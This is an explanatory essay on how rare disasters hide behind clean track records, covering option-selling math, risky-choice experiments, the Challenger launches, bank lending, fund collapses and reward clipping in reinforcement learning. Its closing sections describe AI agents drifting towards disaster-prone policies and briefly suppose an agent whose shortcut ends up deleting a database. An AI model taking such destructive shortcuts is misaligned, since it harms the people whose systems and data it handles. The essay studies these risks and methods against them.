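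If one disaster would hit all ten exposed policies, they succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 60.5%. The safe policy then wins more often than it would with independent disasters, but the evaluator has less to learn from. With independent disasters, about four of the ten exposed policies fail within 50 periods, and an evaluator who keeps the failed policies' records and notices that the winners follow the same strategy can see the danger. But if the disaster is shared, there is a 60.5% chance that none of them fails, in which case the ten clean records are no more informative than one.

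Repeating the competition makes the problem worse. Suppose a firm has 100 traders, of whom 90 follow the safe policy and ten follow exposed policies with independent disasters. After 50 periods, about six of the exposed traders have had no disaster and rank above everyone else, so the top ten contains those six and four safe traders. If the firm replaces its staff with people who copy the top ten in equal numbers, 60 of the 100 now follow exposed policies. After another 50 periods, about 36 of them have had no disaster, and they fill the top ten. Once the firm replaces its staff again, every trader follows an exposed policy. Average earnings per trader have fallen from +0.40 to −0.51 per period, even though the managers chose the best performers each time. A learning algorithm that repeats whatever has worked so far can drift towards exposed policies in the same way.

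The drift depends on the safe policy earning less than the exposed one in ordinary periods. If the safe policy earned 1 per period, the exposed policy could at best tie. Frequent disasters also stop the drift, since a policy with a 5% chance of disaster per period avoids disaster for 50 periods only 7.7% of the time. Long samples stop it too when there are few competitors. Against a single exposed rival, the safe policy becomes more likely to win after 69 periods.

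### Why the most dangerous policy can look best

Let *g* be a policy's ordinary gain, *L* its loss in a disaster and *p* the chance of disaster in each period. A clean record shows an average of *g*, while the true average is (1 − p)g − pL. The record therefore overstates the policy's value by

p(L + g)

which is 0.01 × 151 = 1.51 in the example. Where buyers pay a fair price to pass on a risk, a bigger risk earns a bigger premium, so the seller with the most to lose has the best clean record. All five policies below break even on average.

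| Chance of disaster | Loss | Gain in an ordinary period | Chance of 50 periods without a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 0.51 | 60.5% |
| 1% | 150 | 1.52 | 60.5% |
| 1% | 500 | 5.05 | 60.5% |
| 5% | 150 | 7.89 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,500 | 1.50 | 95.1% |

A policy's ordinary gain rises with both the probability and the size of its possible loss. Few policies with more likely disasters survive a 50-period trial, but a larger loss does not lower the chance of survival, so the trial favours policies whose disasters are rare and enormous. This applies less well outside markets, where a larger possible loss may not bring a larger gain. For example, a driver who overtakes on a blind bend saves the same few seconds whether the oncoming vehicle is a car or a lorry.

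Success also tends to increase the stake. Investors send more money to a fund that has done well, and funds like Lo's reinvest their gains. With a constant stake, the example policy earns enough in 150 clean periods to cover one disaster. If the stake instead grows by 2% per period, it is 7.2 times its original size after 100 clean periods. By then the policy has gained 312 units in total, and a disaster would cost 1,087. At this growth rate, the possible loss is always more than three times the total gains. At any growth rate above 1/150, or 0.67% per period, the total gains never cover the possible loss.

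### Choosing from experience

People who learn from their own results often make the same mistake as the firm. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a series of choices between two options. Half of the students read a description of the payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons and could press them as often as they liked to draw sample outcomes, with no money at stake, before choosing one option to play for real money.

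One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by sampling.

| Option with the rare event | Alternative | Rare event | Chose it from description | Chose it from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of +4 | +3 for certain | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
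| 10% chance of −32 | −3 for certain | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of −4 | −3 for certain | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of +32 | +3 for certain | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 20% chance of +4 | 25% chance of +3 | Winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 2.5% chance of +32 | 25% chance of +3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

Sampling made students more likely to choose options with a rare bad outcome and less likely to choose options with a rare good outcome, as if they underestimated the chance of the rare event. Each percentage comes from only 25 students, but the effect is in the same direction in all six problems and statistically significant in five.

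The students drew a median of 15 times in total, or about seven times from each option, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Small samples tend to have this effect because the distribution of how often a rare event appears in them is lopsided. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option where the rare event has a 10% chance on each draw, about 392 of them see it once or never, 285 see it the expected two times and 323 see it more often.

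### Missing the disaster or giving it too little weight

The students may have gambled because they had not seen the large loss, or because they had seen it and gave it too little weight. A larger sample would help only in the first case. In the choice involving a loss of 32, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble. Of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected, six (46%) gambled. That is not far from the 36% who gambled after reading the description, so luck in sampling accounts for most of the difference between students who sampled and those who read the description in this problem. Thirteen students are too few to show whether anything else was involved.

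Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error explained the whole effect, but Barron and Ursino disputed this in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013). The largest body of evidence comes from Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), which covers more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. On average, choices from description and from experience differed by 9.7 percentage points in the direction Hertwig and colleagues had found. When one option was safe and the other risky, the gap was about 20 points, and it was larger for rarer events. When both options were risky, the gap almost disappeared on this measure but remained on a second one.

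Wulff and colleagues identified small samples as the largest cause. When people could decide when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. Small samples also made the choice look easier by exaggerating the difference between the two options' averages, which was typically about 40% in the samples people drew, compared with 19% in the descriptions. People whose samples lacked an outcome chose the option with the better sample average 89% of the time, as an outcome-based evaluator would.

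The gap persisted when researchers reduced or removed the sampling error, for example by making people draw 100 times. It averaged 14.8 points in those experiments and ranged from 3.5 to 26.1. Some of the methods had side effects that make the results hard to interpret, so Wulff and colleagues also looked at ordinary trials in which people happened to see outcomes at close to their true frequencies, and found a gap there too. Sampling error is therefore not the only cause, although nobody has settled how much the others contribute. One candidate is that people pay more attention to recent draws, which seldom include a rare event. In the Technion experiment, the second half of each student's draws predicted 75% of choices and the first half 59%, but later studies of this effect have had conflicting results.

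People may neglect an event when they choose even if they know it is fairly common. *Self-truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision than descriptive frequency information* (2023) cites several experiments in which people overestimated how often a rare event had occurred but chose as if it were less likely. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (2023) reports that this neglect is weaker when the rare event is also the most extreme outcome. People may therefore neglect disasters less than other rare events, but rarity had a considerably larger effect than extremeness in that experiment.

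People who choose repeatedly often take bad risks even when they are told the odds. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 students chose a house in a simulated world for 400 rounds. Houses in the safe village earned 10 points a round. Houses in two risky villages earned more but had a 0.9% chance of a disaster in each round. The screen displayed that chance and the size of the loss throughout. In the harsher half of the experiment, students lost 819 points in a disaster, which brought the risky villages' average down to about 7.5 points a round, yet they chose the safe village just 52% of the time.

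The payoffs help to explain why. The published averages imply that a risky house earned 15 points in an ordinary round. Someone who stayed in one for all 200 rounds of the harsher half would earn more than someone in the safe village if at most one disaster struck, which had about a 46% chance of happening. We would therefore expect almost half of the people who always took the risk to get results that confirmed their choice. The students were playing for a bonus of around $2.50 and might have been more careful with their own savings.

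### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have become a disaster but by chance did not. It contains information that a clean record leaves out, so it should make people more cautious. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the manager whose mission failed.

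In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who did not. A run of near misses with no disaster can be good evidence that a danger is smaller than people thought, so Dillon and Tinsley checked whether people took more risk because they had revised their estimates. They concluded that the near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

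Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risk after a near miss when they see it as a disaster that did not happen, but can take less when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. In a summary for PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, the researchers give the example of a house that escaped a mudslide only because of where some trees happened to stand. The owner could conclude that the house is safe or that the hillside is dangerous.

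This may be why near misses had a different effect in the simulated villages. Students whose own house escaped damage could see their neighbours' blackened houses on the map, and slightly more of these students than usual moved away. Many more moved after a disaster struck their own house.

### The Challenger launches

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier flights, but each time a second ring had held, as Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts. NASA waived its own requirements for the rings and kept flying.

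The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. Engineers find a departure from the design, decide it is acceptable, and treat it as normal when it happens again. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the damage did not look alarming at the time. Flights with little or no damage often followed a flight with damage, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. The worst cases came in such unusual circumstances that a repeat seemed unlikely. Eventually damage was so frequent that it seemed a normal part of how the machine worked, and every safe return strengthened the belief that it did not threaten the flight.

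Vaughan found no plot to hide the O-ring problem from senior managers. People throughout NASA knew about it, and the agency did stop flights for faults it considered clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. But senior reviewers relied on the project engineers for their information, so at each review they repeated the earlier judgement that the rings were safe. NASA was also under pressure to keep to its schedule and secure funding from Congress. The same pattern recurred with foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. A piece of this foam destroyed Columbia in 2003.

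Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected to using past flights as evidence of safety. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Before the accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance of 24 flights without a loss, so the clean record was hardly evidence against their estimate.

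The flights had also produced warnings that are left out of a count of safe returns. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and tests suggested the ring would fail only when cut three times as deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant the engineers did not understand what was happening. He compared the reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

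Vaughan's account persuasively explains how sensible people came to accept the risk, but it starts from two known disasters. Shuttles had faults on every mission, and most of them never destroyed anything. The two accidents alone can't show how often organisations that tolerate small faults go on to have a disaster.

### Disaster myopia in banks

Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, described a similar process across a whole industry. They defined *disaster myopia* as a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of rare, damaging shocks, and traced it to two habits. People judge an event's probability by how easily they can recall an example, so a shock seems less likely as time passes since the last one. And once the probability seems low enough, busy managers treat it as zero.

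Foreign lending has produced long periods of very small losses followed by short periods of enormous ones. Of roughly 800 foreign bond issues sold in the United States in the 1920s, only two had any interruption in payments before the boom ended. By 1937, 84% of the bonds issued from 1920 to 1930 were in default. When banks expanded their foreign lending in the 1970s, most of the bankers who remembered the defaults had left. Citibank's average losses from 1971 to 1980 were 0.29% of its foreign loans and 0.70% of its domestic loans, so the foreign loans looked safer.

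The Latin American debt crisis began in August 1982. That December, the nine largest American international banks had exposures averaging 49% of their capital in Brazil and 45% in Mexico. Eight of the ten largest American banks had lent more than their equity to five countries that were struggling to pay. Walter Wriston, who had run Citibank until 1984, still defended such lending in *Risk & Other Four-Letter Words* (1986). He recalled lending to France, Britain, Italy and nearly every country in Latin America when each was in bad shape, and said that every loan had been repaid in time.

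A bank that remembers the last disaster and prices for another may be driven out by competitors before the next one comes. In the insurance example from the first section, a seller who knows that the chance of disaster is 1% must charge 1.52 to break even. A rival who believes it is 0.5% will accept about 0.75 and take all the customers. Guttentag and Herring argued that competition can drive out prudent banks in the same way, because a bank that ignores the risk of a rare shock may survive for decades. From 1973 to 1980, an average of 66 institutions a year entered the international loan market for the first time. Margins narrowed, and banks could maintain their return on capital by holding less capital against their loans. They became more exposed to a shock and less able to withstand it.

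Guttentag and Herring admitted that nobody can prove their disaster myopia hypothesis. If the true probability of a shock is unknown, it is impossible to show that a bank took too much risk, even after the shock has happened. The evidence fits the hypothesis, but it also fits other explanations. Banks that expected a government rescue, or that paid loan officers for each year's new business, could have made the same loans while judging the danger perfectly accurately. A careful statistician may also lower the estimated probability as quiet years accumulate.

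### When people fear rare disasters too much

People sometimes give rare disasters too much weight. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *prospect theory* describes how people choose between gambles whose odds they are told. It assumes that they act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this can lead parents and doctors to disagree about vaccination. Parents read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, while a doctor may have vaccinated children for years without seeing one. The parents may worry too much and the doctor too little, though both have access to the same statistics.

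A recent and spectacular disaster can also cause an overreaction. In the simulated villages, a rare disaster that destroyed nearly every house drove away more students than frequent small ones did, although each house faced the same risk. Liang and colleagues cite Gerd Gigerenzer's research on the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many Americans drove instead of flying, and substantially more people died than would have if they had flown.

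If people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, they can overreact to a disaster and later neglect the risk of another. Demand for protection would then be strongest just after a disaster. Sellers of disaster insurance would face the most competition after a long quiet period, when buyers pay least and the accumulated exposure is greatest.

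## Funds and firms that collapsed after long good records

Victor Niederhoffer's hedge funds failed in 1997 much as Lo's fictional put-selling fund could have. Niederhoffer was a celebrated trader who had once managed about $100 million for George Soros, according to a profile in Bloomberg Markets (2006). His funds had sold puts on the S&P 500. On 27 October US shares fell by about 7%, and the funds could not meet a demand for more margin. Their brokers closed the positions, and the funds' entire capital appeared to be gone. *Option Strategies* (Santa-Clara and Saretto, 2004) reprints his letter to investors. In it he wrote, "We took risks. We were successful for a long time," and said that waiting one more day might have avoided the liquidation.

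Niederhoffer's investors had a warning two months earlier, in August, when he lost nearly half of a $130 million fund by betting on a recovery in Thailand, according to *The iconoclast of Brooklyn*, a profile on Risk.net. The remaining portfolio was worth $70 million in October, according to Euromoney's *Overgrown and full of deadwood*. He later ran another fund, Matador, which fell by more than 75%. Salmon's *The Third Fall of Victor Niederhoffer* counts that as a second collapse within a decade.

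The table compares his funds with five other well-known cases.

| Case | Record before | Exposure | Trigger and loss | What evaluators could have seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niederhoffer, 1997 | Long success, then a large loss in August | Sold puts on US shares | One-day market fall; all capital | The puts, in a list of positions |
| Long-Term Capital Management, 1998 | Gains of about 40%, 40% and 20% a year | Borrowed bets on calmer markets | Russian default; almost 90% of capital | The borrowing, in a regulatory filing |
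| Integral, 2001 | "Highest Sharpe ratio in the industry" | Sold puts on US shares | Nearly $43 million of one investor's money | The manager's own sales pitch |
| AIG, 2008 | Years of steady fees | Insurance on mortgage-related securities | Housing crash; a $180 billion bailout | Collateral terms in its contracts |
| XIV, 2018 | Nearly elevenfold rise in seven years | Bet against volatility | 4.1% fall in shares; 96% of its value | Warnings in the prospectus |
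| Structured Alpha, 2020 | $11 billion raised from institutions | Sold options with weak protection | Covid crash; over $7 billion | Falsified reports |

### Exposure that investors were told about

XIV was a note that the bank Credit Suisse launched in November 2010. Each day its value moved by the same percentage as an index of VIX futures, but in the opposite direction. VIX futures rise when traders expect larger swings in share prices, so the note gained in calm markets. If the futures doubled in a single day, the note would be worth nothing.

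Credit Suisse's *Pricing Supplement No. VLS ETN-1/A5* (2011) gives the exchange-traded notes (ETNs) a starting value of $100, or $10 after adjusting for a later ten-for-one split. By 2 February 2018 their value had reached $108.37. But the 2011 document said that the notes would probably be worth close to zero after 20 years in almost any scenario. The January 2018 version said more bluntly, "The long term expected value of your ETNs is zero." It described the notes as tools for managing a portfolio from day to day and warned, in a passage that SLCG Economic Consulting quotes, that Credit Suisse could terminate them if the futures rose by more than 80% in a day.

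On Monday 5 February the S&P 500 fell by 4.1%. According to *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, XIV fell to $72.59 in regular trading and to just over $4 within 15 minutes of the close. Credit Suisse terminated the notes and paid $5.99 for each. Someone who had bought at the launch and held for seven years would therefore have lost 40%, despite the earlier elevenfold gain. Investors lost about $1.8 billion in total.

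Investors who sued the bank say that the warnings left out the effect of its own hedging. According to their complaint, a 4% fall in shares should have raised VIX futures by 15% to 25%, but they nearly doubled because Credit Suisse bought more than 105,000 of them, about a quarter of the market, in those 15 minutes to protect itself. Similar purchases had deepened XIV's falls in 2011, 2015 and 2016, yet the offering documents said the bank had no reason to expect its hedging to have a material effect. The appeals court, which had to accept these allegations as true at that stage, let the claims of manipulation and misleading disclosure proceed. In February 2025 a judge allowed investors alleging manipulation to sue as a group, but not those alleging misrepresentation, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Cohen Milstein in *Set Capital, et al. v. Credit Suisse Group AG, et al*.

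Even if the complaint is right, the documents did tell investors that they could lose everything. The three earlier falls were also near misses of the kind Dillon and Tinsley studied. Each time the note recovered, and anyone who had bought during the fall did well. More warnings would probably have achieved little. A limit on the share of a portfolio that could go into such a note would have protected investors whether or not they read the prospectus.

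The Art Institute of Chicago invested with Integral Investment Management, run by Conrad Seghers, a biologist turned money manager. Museum officials recalled Seghers saying that he could guarantee 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, and that the fund could lose money only if the shares underlying its options fell by more than 30%. This is the payoff of someone who sells puts, with the 30% threshold presented as protection. Goetzmann and colleagues suggest that the museum might have avoided its loss if it had known how the fund achieved its Sharpe ratio, but the sales pitch already gave it reason to ask how much it would lose if shares fell by 35% or 40%.

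### Exposure that models understated

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had some of the best-known financial economists among its partners, including two who won the Nobel prize in 1997. It held thousands of positions in bonds, shares and derivatives around the world. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the official report of the US President's Working Group on Financial Markets, found that most of these positions amounted to a single bet that investors would come to demand less extra return for holding assets that were risky or hard to sell. Like a seller of insurance, LTCM would gain as markets grew calmer and lose when investors panicked.

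At the end of 1997, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) returned $2.7 billion to its investors, leaving $4.8 billion of capital, but apparently kept its positions as large as before. By August 1998 it had more than $125 billion of assets, so a loss of 4% on those assets would have wiped out all the capital it had in January. LTCM nevertheless maintained that its risk was similar to that of owning the S&P 500 without borrowing, and that its returns were almost unrelated to share prices.

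LTCM's risk models relied on data from calmer years, in which its markets seldom fell together. When Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts on 17 August 1998, investors everywhere sold risky assets at once. The fund lost $550 million on 21 August alone, according to Times Higher Education's *A $4.5bn hole in the hedge*, and $1.8 billion over the month. It could not sell quickly without pushing prices further against itself. In September fourteen banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion and took 90% of the fund.

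LTCM gave its investors and lenders balance sheets and income statements, which revealed little about how its bets were related. But *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the futures regulator received a filing in March 1998 that showed the size of the fund's borrowing and its huge derivatives positions. The regulator found nothing in it to question. Bank examiners looked at what each bank stood to lose after collateral, which seemed small. Regulators told the GAO that lenders had relied too heavily on the partners' reputations.

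The partners had also invested heavily in the fund, and their stake had grown from $150 million in 1994 to $1.6 billion in 1998. This makes the fund a difficult case for Taleb and Sandis, who want risk-takers to share the harm. A personal stake discourages managers from hiding a danger they know about, but it offers much less protection against a danger they have misjudged.

The insurer AIG misjudged a different kind of risk, that of the *credit default swaps* sold by its Financial Products unit. These contracts compensate the buyer if a bond or other debt defaults. Many covered the safest portions of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by pools of mortgage-related and other debt. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, the unit earned an annual fee of well under 1% of the amount insured. The unit was almost certain that it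 would never have to cover a default on these portions, and it made no provision for a fall in their value.

The contracts, however, required AIG to hand over collateral if the insured securities lost value or if its own credit rating fell, so AIG could run out of cash before anything defaulted. Ordinary bond insurers did not face this danger, because regulations barred them from paying out before an actual loss. As the securities fell in value, AIG had to post more collateral, and the GAO calls the swaps a significant source of its cash shortage. Heavy losses from AIG's securities-lending business by August 2008 also contributed. The bailout eventually reached $180 billion, according to Life Insurance International.

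Forster (2010), an executive at the AIG unit, testified that the memos used to approve these deals typically listed every underlying bond with its rating and gave the risk according to a model named after the economist Gary Gorton. He thought the memos were comprehensive. Yet the inquiry's majority report, as its Democratic members summarised it for ThinkAdvisor (2011), found that senior management did not know the terms and risks of a $79 billion exposure. Someone had to read the contracts and work out how much cash AIG would need if prices fell by, say, a third, and better estimates of default would not have shown this.

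Citigroup made a similar mistake with what it called liquidity puts. For an annual fee, it promised to buy short-term debt issued by CDOs if nobody else would. The bank judged the risk by the quality of the assets behind the debt and did not consider a general market panic. When the panic came, Citigroup had to take all the debt onto its balance sheet. According to an internal document, probably written later, the bank paid its traders for creating the deals regardless of later losses, which gave them a reason to sell the puts too cheaply.

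### Exposure that managers falsified

The Structured Alpha funds, run by a US subsidiary of the German insurer Allianz, combined an investment in a market index with options trading. By the end of 2019 they had attracted about $11 billion. The SEC (2022) counted roughly 114 institutional investors, including pension funds for teachers and bus drivers. The funds charged no management fee but took 30% of any return above the index.

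The marketing material promised protection against a crash through puts with strike prices 10% to 25% below the market. The Department of Justice's indictment of the lead manager, Gregoire Tournant, alleges that he abandoned this promise in late 2015, when such puts had become more expensive. His team bought cheaper ones instead, often with strike prices more than 30% below the market and later sometimes more than 50%. If the market fell by 25% and stayed there until the options expired, these puts would pay nothing. According to the indictment, Tournant told a colleague to buy enough of them to pass the stress test that the firm's risk department used.

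Many investors requested the funds' risk reports, which estimated losses in various market crashes, and some asked for daily returns or lists of positions. The managers altered the figures before sending them. In one report, they changed a projected crash loss from 42.15% to 4.15% by deleting a digit. They also changed an actual one-day loss during the market turmoil of August 2015 from 18.26% to 9.26%.

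When the pandemic sent markets down in early 2020, the funds lost more than $7 billion. The Wealth Advisor reports that five of them lost between 49% and 97% of their value in three months.

Investors would normally expose a strategy like this by inspecting positions and asking about crash scenarios, but here the managers controlled the answers. Investors could have discovered the fraud by getting accurate risk reports directly from the separate Allianz subsidiary that prepared them. Tournant had told investors that Allianz was a "master cop" monitoring every position he took, but according to the indictment, nobody at Allianz checked whether the funds were buying the protection they had promised.

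The Allianz subsidiary admitted breaking the law, and it and its parent agreed to pay over $5 billion in restitution. Tournant pleaded guilty in 2024 (Caproasia, 2024). He received three years of probation with 18 months of home confinement, a $250,000 fine and an order to forfeit $17.6 million (SEC, 2025). The fine and forfeiture together amounted to less than a third of his earnings, which the indictment put at more than $60 million.

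### What a list of failures leaves out

These six cases are famous because they failed. Funds that held similar positions and survived, or closed quietly after a few good years, do not appear in court filings or official inquiries. The six collapses could have come from a dozen such funds or from several thousand, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such funds collapse.

Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. In the GAO's comparison, LTCM had about $28 of assets for every dollar of capital, while Merrill Lynch had $30 and Goldman Sachs $34. Neither of those two firms collapsed in 1998, but an evaluator who rejected LTCM for its borrowing alone would have had to reject them too. The SEC pointed out that the securities firms' assets were less volatile, so an evaluator could learn little from the ratio without knowing what each firm owned.

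Studying a whole strategy avoids the problem of looking only at funds that failed. Santa-Clara and Saretto calculated the returns from selling S&P 500 options between 1985 and 2002, which includes the 1987 crash. Selling puts about 10% below the market, with about 45 days to run, earned an average of 59% of the options' price each month, although the worst month lost about 20 times that price. Crashes would have had to be two or three times as frequent for an investor to avoid option-selling strategies altogether. On these figures, a seller with enough capital to survive the crash would have come out well ahead.

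Few sellers could have earned those averages, because margin calls would have forced many out, as they forced out Niederhoffer. Selling puts and calls together, one of the best strategies, had a Sharpe ratio as high as 1.69 before accounting for margin calls and a negative one after.

The study measures returns on standard trades, not the share of funds that collapse. That share depends heavily on how much each fund borrows and how many options it sells. Measuring it would require a list of every fund with this kind of exposure on a given date and a record of what happened to each, including those that quietly closed.

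## Rare disasters in the training of AI agents

An AI agent can learn a tail-risk strategy even when it has no client to deceive and no fee to earn. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent attempts a task many times and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, or episode. After each batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Developers use this method to train robots, game players, and language models that write code or operate computers.

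A reinforcement learning algorithm calculates each change to the agent from the episodes in a batch. A disaster that was possible but did not happen in any of those episodes has no effect on the change. Reinforcement learning is therefore a form of outcome-based evaluation repeated thousands of times, and each repetition moves the agent a little further towards whatever has produced high rewards.

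### A batch of 50 episodes

Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose the previous section's exposed policy (a 1% chance of −150, otherwise +1) or its safe policy (always +0.5), and it tries each policy 25 times in a batch of 50 episodes. The batch has a 77.8% chance of containing no disaster. In that case, the exposed policy averages 0.5 more than the safe one, and the algorithm makes the agent more likely to choose it. If the batch contains one disaster, the exposed policy averages 5.54 less, and the algorithm makes the agent less likely to choose it, with an adjustment about 11 times as large.

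Over all possible batches, the average difference is −1.01, which is the true difference between the two policies, so the training signal is correct on average. An algorithm that took small enough steps over enough batches would learn to avoid the exposed policy. But one enormous correction can undo much of what an agent has learned, so developers often limit such corrections. They may *clip* rewards, for example by counting any loss greater than 1 as a loss of 1. They may also *normalise* them by subtracting the batch's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

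| Disasters in the batch | Chance | Exposed minus safe, original rewards | With clipping at −1 | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | +0.50 | +0.50 | +2.00 |
| One | 19.6% | −5.54 | +0.42 | −0.26 |
| Two | 2.4% | −11.58 | +0.34 | −0.39 |
| Average over all batches | | −1.01 | +0.48 | +1.49 |

Both adjustments reverse the average signal, so the agent learns to prefer the exposed policy even though disasters occur in its training data. Clipping does this here whenever the limit on losses is below 49. Normalisation does it because a disaster raises the batch's standard deviation from 0.25 to about 21, which shrinks the correction from that batch. Normalisation would not reverse the signal if ordinary rewards had a standard deviation of about 7 or more, or if the algorithm divided every batch by the same number.

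When disasters are rarer, even the original rewards may not reveal the risk. If the exposed policy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster per episode, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 episodes will contain none. An agent that later performs millions of tasks with that policy would almost certainly cause some.

### Making disasters common in simulation

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) proposed a form of importance sampling: training in a simulator that produces disasters far more often than they really occur, then giving each one less weight. Suppose disasters occur in half of the exposed policy's simulated episodes. The algorithm multiplies each disaster's reward by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each ordinary reward by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. A disaster then counts as −3 and an ordinary episode as +1.98, which gives the correct average of −0.51.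 The standard deviation falls from 15 to 2.5, so 50 of these episodes estimate the average about as precisely as 1,800 episodes with disasters at their real frequency.

Frank and colleagues' algorithm also adjusts how often disasters occur in the simulation, according to how much they contribute to the policy's value. They tested it on a simulated telecommunications network that joined ten North American cities with no spare routes, so any broken link cut some cities off and brought a large penalty. Each link failed about once every four years. The algorithm raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days, and its estimate of the network's value settled quickly. Ordinary learning reached the same value, but much more slowly and with large fluctuations.

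The method needs a simulator that can produce the disaster, and the developer has to know the disaster's true probability. It estimates the value of a fixed policy but does not search for a better one. *FIRE* (2022) extended the method to an algorithm that also learns which actions to take, in a system that moves computing services between machines that may fail. In both cases the rare event is an outside failure that happens whatever the agent does. An agent that deletes the wrong files causes the disaster itself, so a simulator would have to reproduce the situations in which the agent might delete them.

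Some learning methods get more information from ordinary data. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* analyses a method that updates its estimate for one situation using its estimate for the next, without waiting for the episode to end. For systems with a finite number of states, the paper proves that this method can estimate rare-event quantities from far less data than averaging the results of complete episodes.

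### Learning to avoid a disaster, then forgetting it

An agent may also relapse after it has learned to avoid a disaster. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, and can step left or right. Higher positions earn more reward, but the episode ends if the player falls off either edge. The best policy is to go right below a certain height and left above it.

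Researchers trained a *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that predicts the long-run reward of each possible action, on a game in which the agent can fall off an edge. A DQN learns from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experiences that typically keeps only the most recent ones. The agent quickly learned to avoid the edge. As training continued, it stopped falling, so its falls disappeared from the buffer. Without those examples, the network's predictions for positions near the edge could become inaccurate. Eventually the agent moved right wherever it stood and fell off again. In another game, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent settled into dropping the pole at a constant rate.

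A larger penalty for falling does not solve the problem, because the buffer discards the penalty along with the fall. Replaying the falls more often did not help either. A program that stored a separate value for every situation would not forget in this way, but real tasks have far too many situations for that.

Lipton and colleagues instead trained a second network, the *fear model*, to predict whether a disaster was only a few steps away. It learned from permanent stores of dangerous and safe situations, and its predictions reduced the agent's reward near danger. With this addition, every agent in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. In the pole game, some agents kept failing because their fear models reacted only five steps before a disaster, which was too late to recover.

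The fear model cannot predict a kind of disaster that has never happened, because it learns only from earlier ones. It also did not always reduce disasters. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents with a fear model scored more points than agents without one but died about as often. These experiments used older algorithms and, for the two simple games, very small networks. Developers often train language models on fresh episodes instead of a replay buffer, but a model that has stopped making a mistake could relapse in a similar way if its new episodes no longer include the consequences.

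### Recent methods

Newer work tries to learn more from the few bad results that do occur. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) trained neural networks to hedge financial risks by minimising the average loss in the worst cases (CVaR). If those are the worst 0.1% of cases, a sample of 1,000 simulated market histories contains only one. Their method therefore fits a curve from extreme value theory to a larger group of moderately bad results and extrapolates to the extremes. The resulting networks behaved much like networks trained on the observed worst cases alone when markets were normal, but lost less in extreme scenarios at every training sample size tested.

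This extrapolation works only if moderately bad results help predict the extreme ones. The 50-episode example has no moderately bad results, because the exposed policy either gains 1 or loses 150. Extrapolation would also fail for an agent that takes a shortcut with no visible ill effects until it deletes a database.

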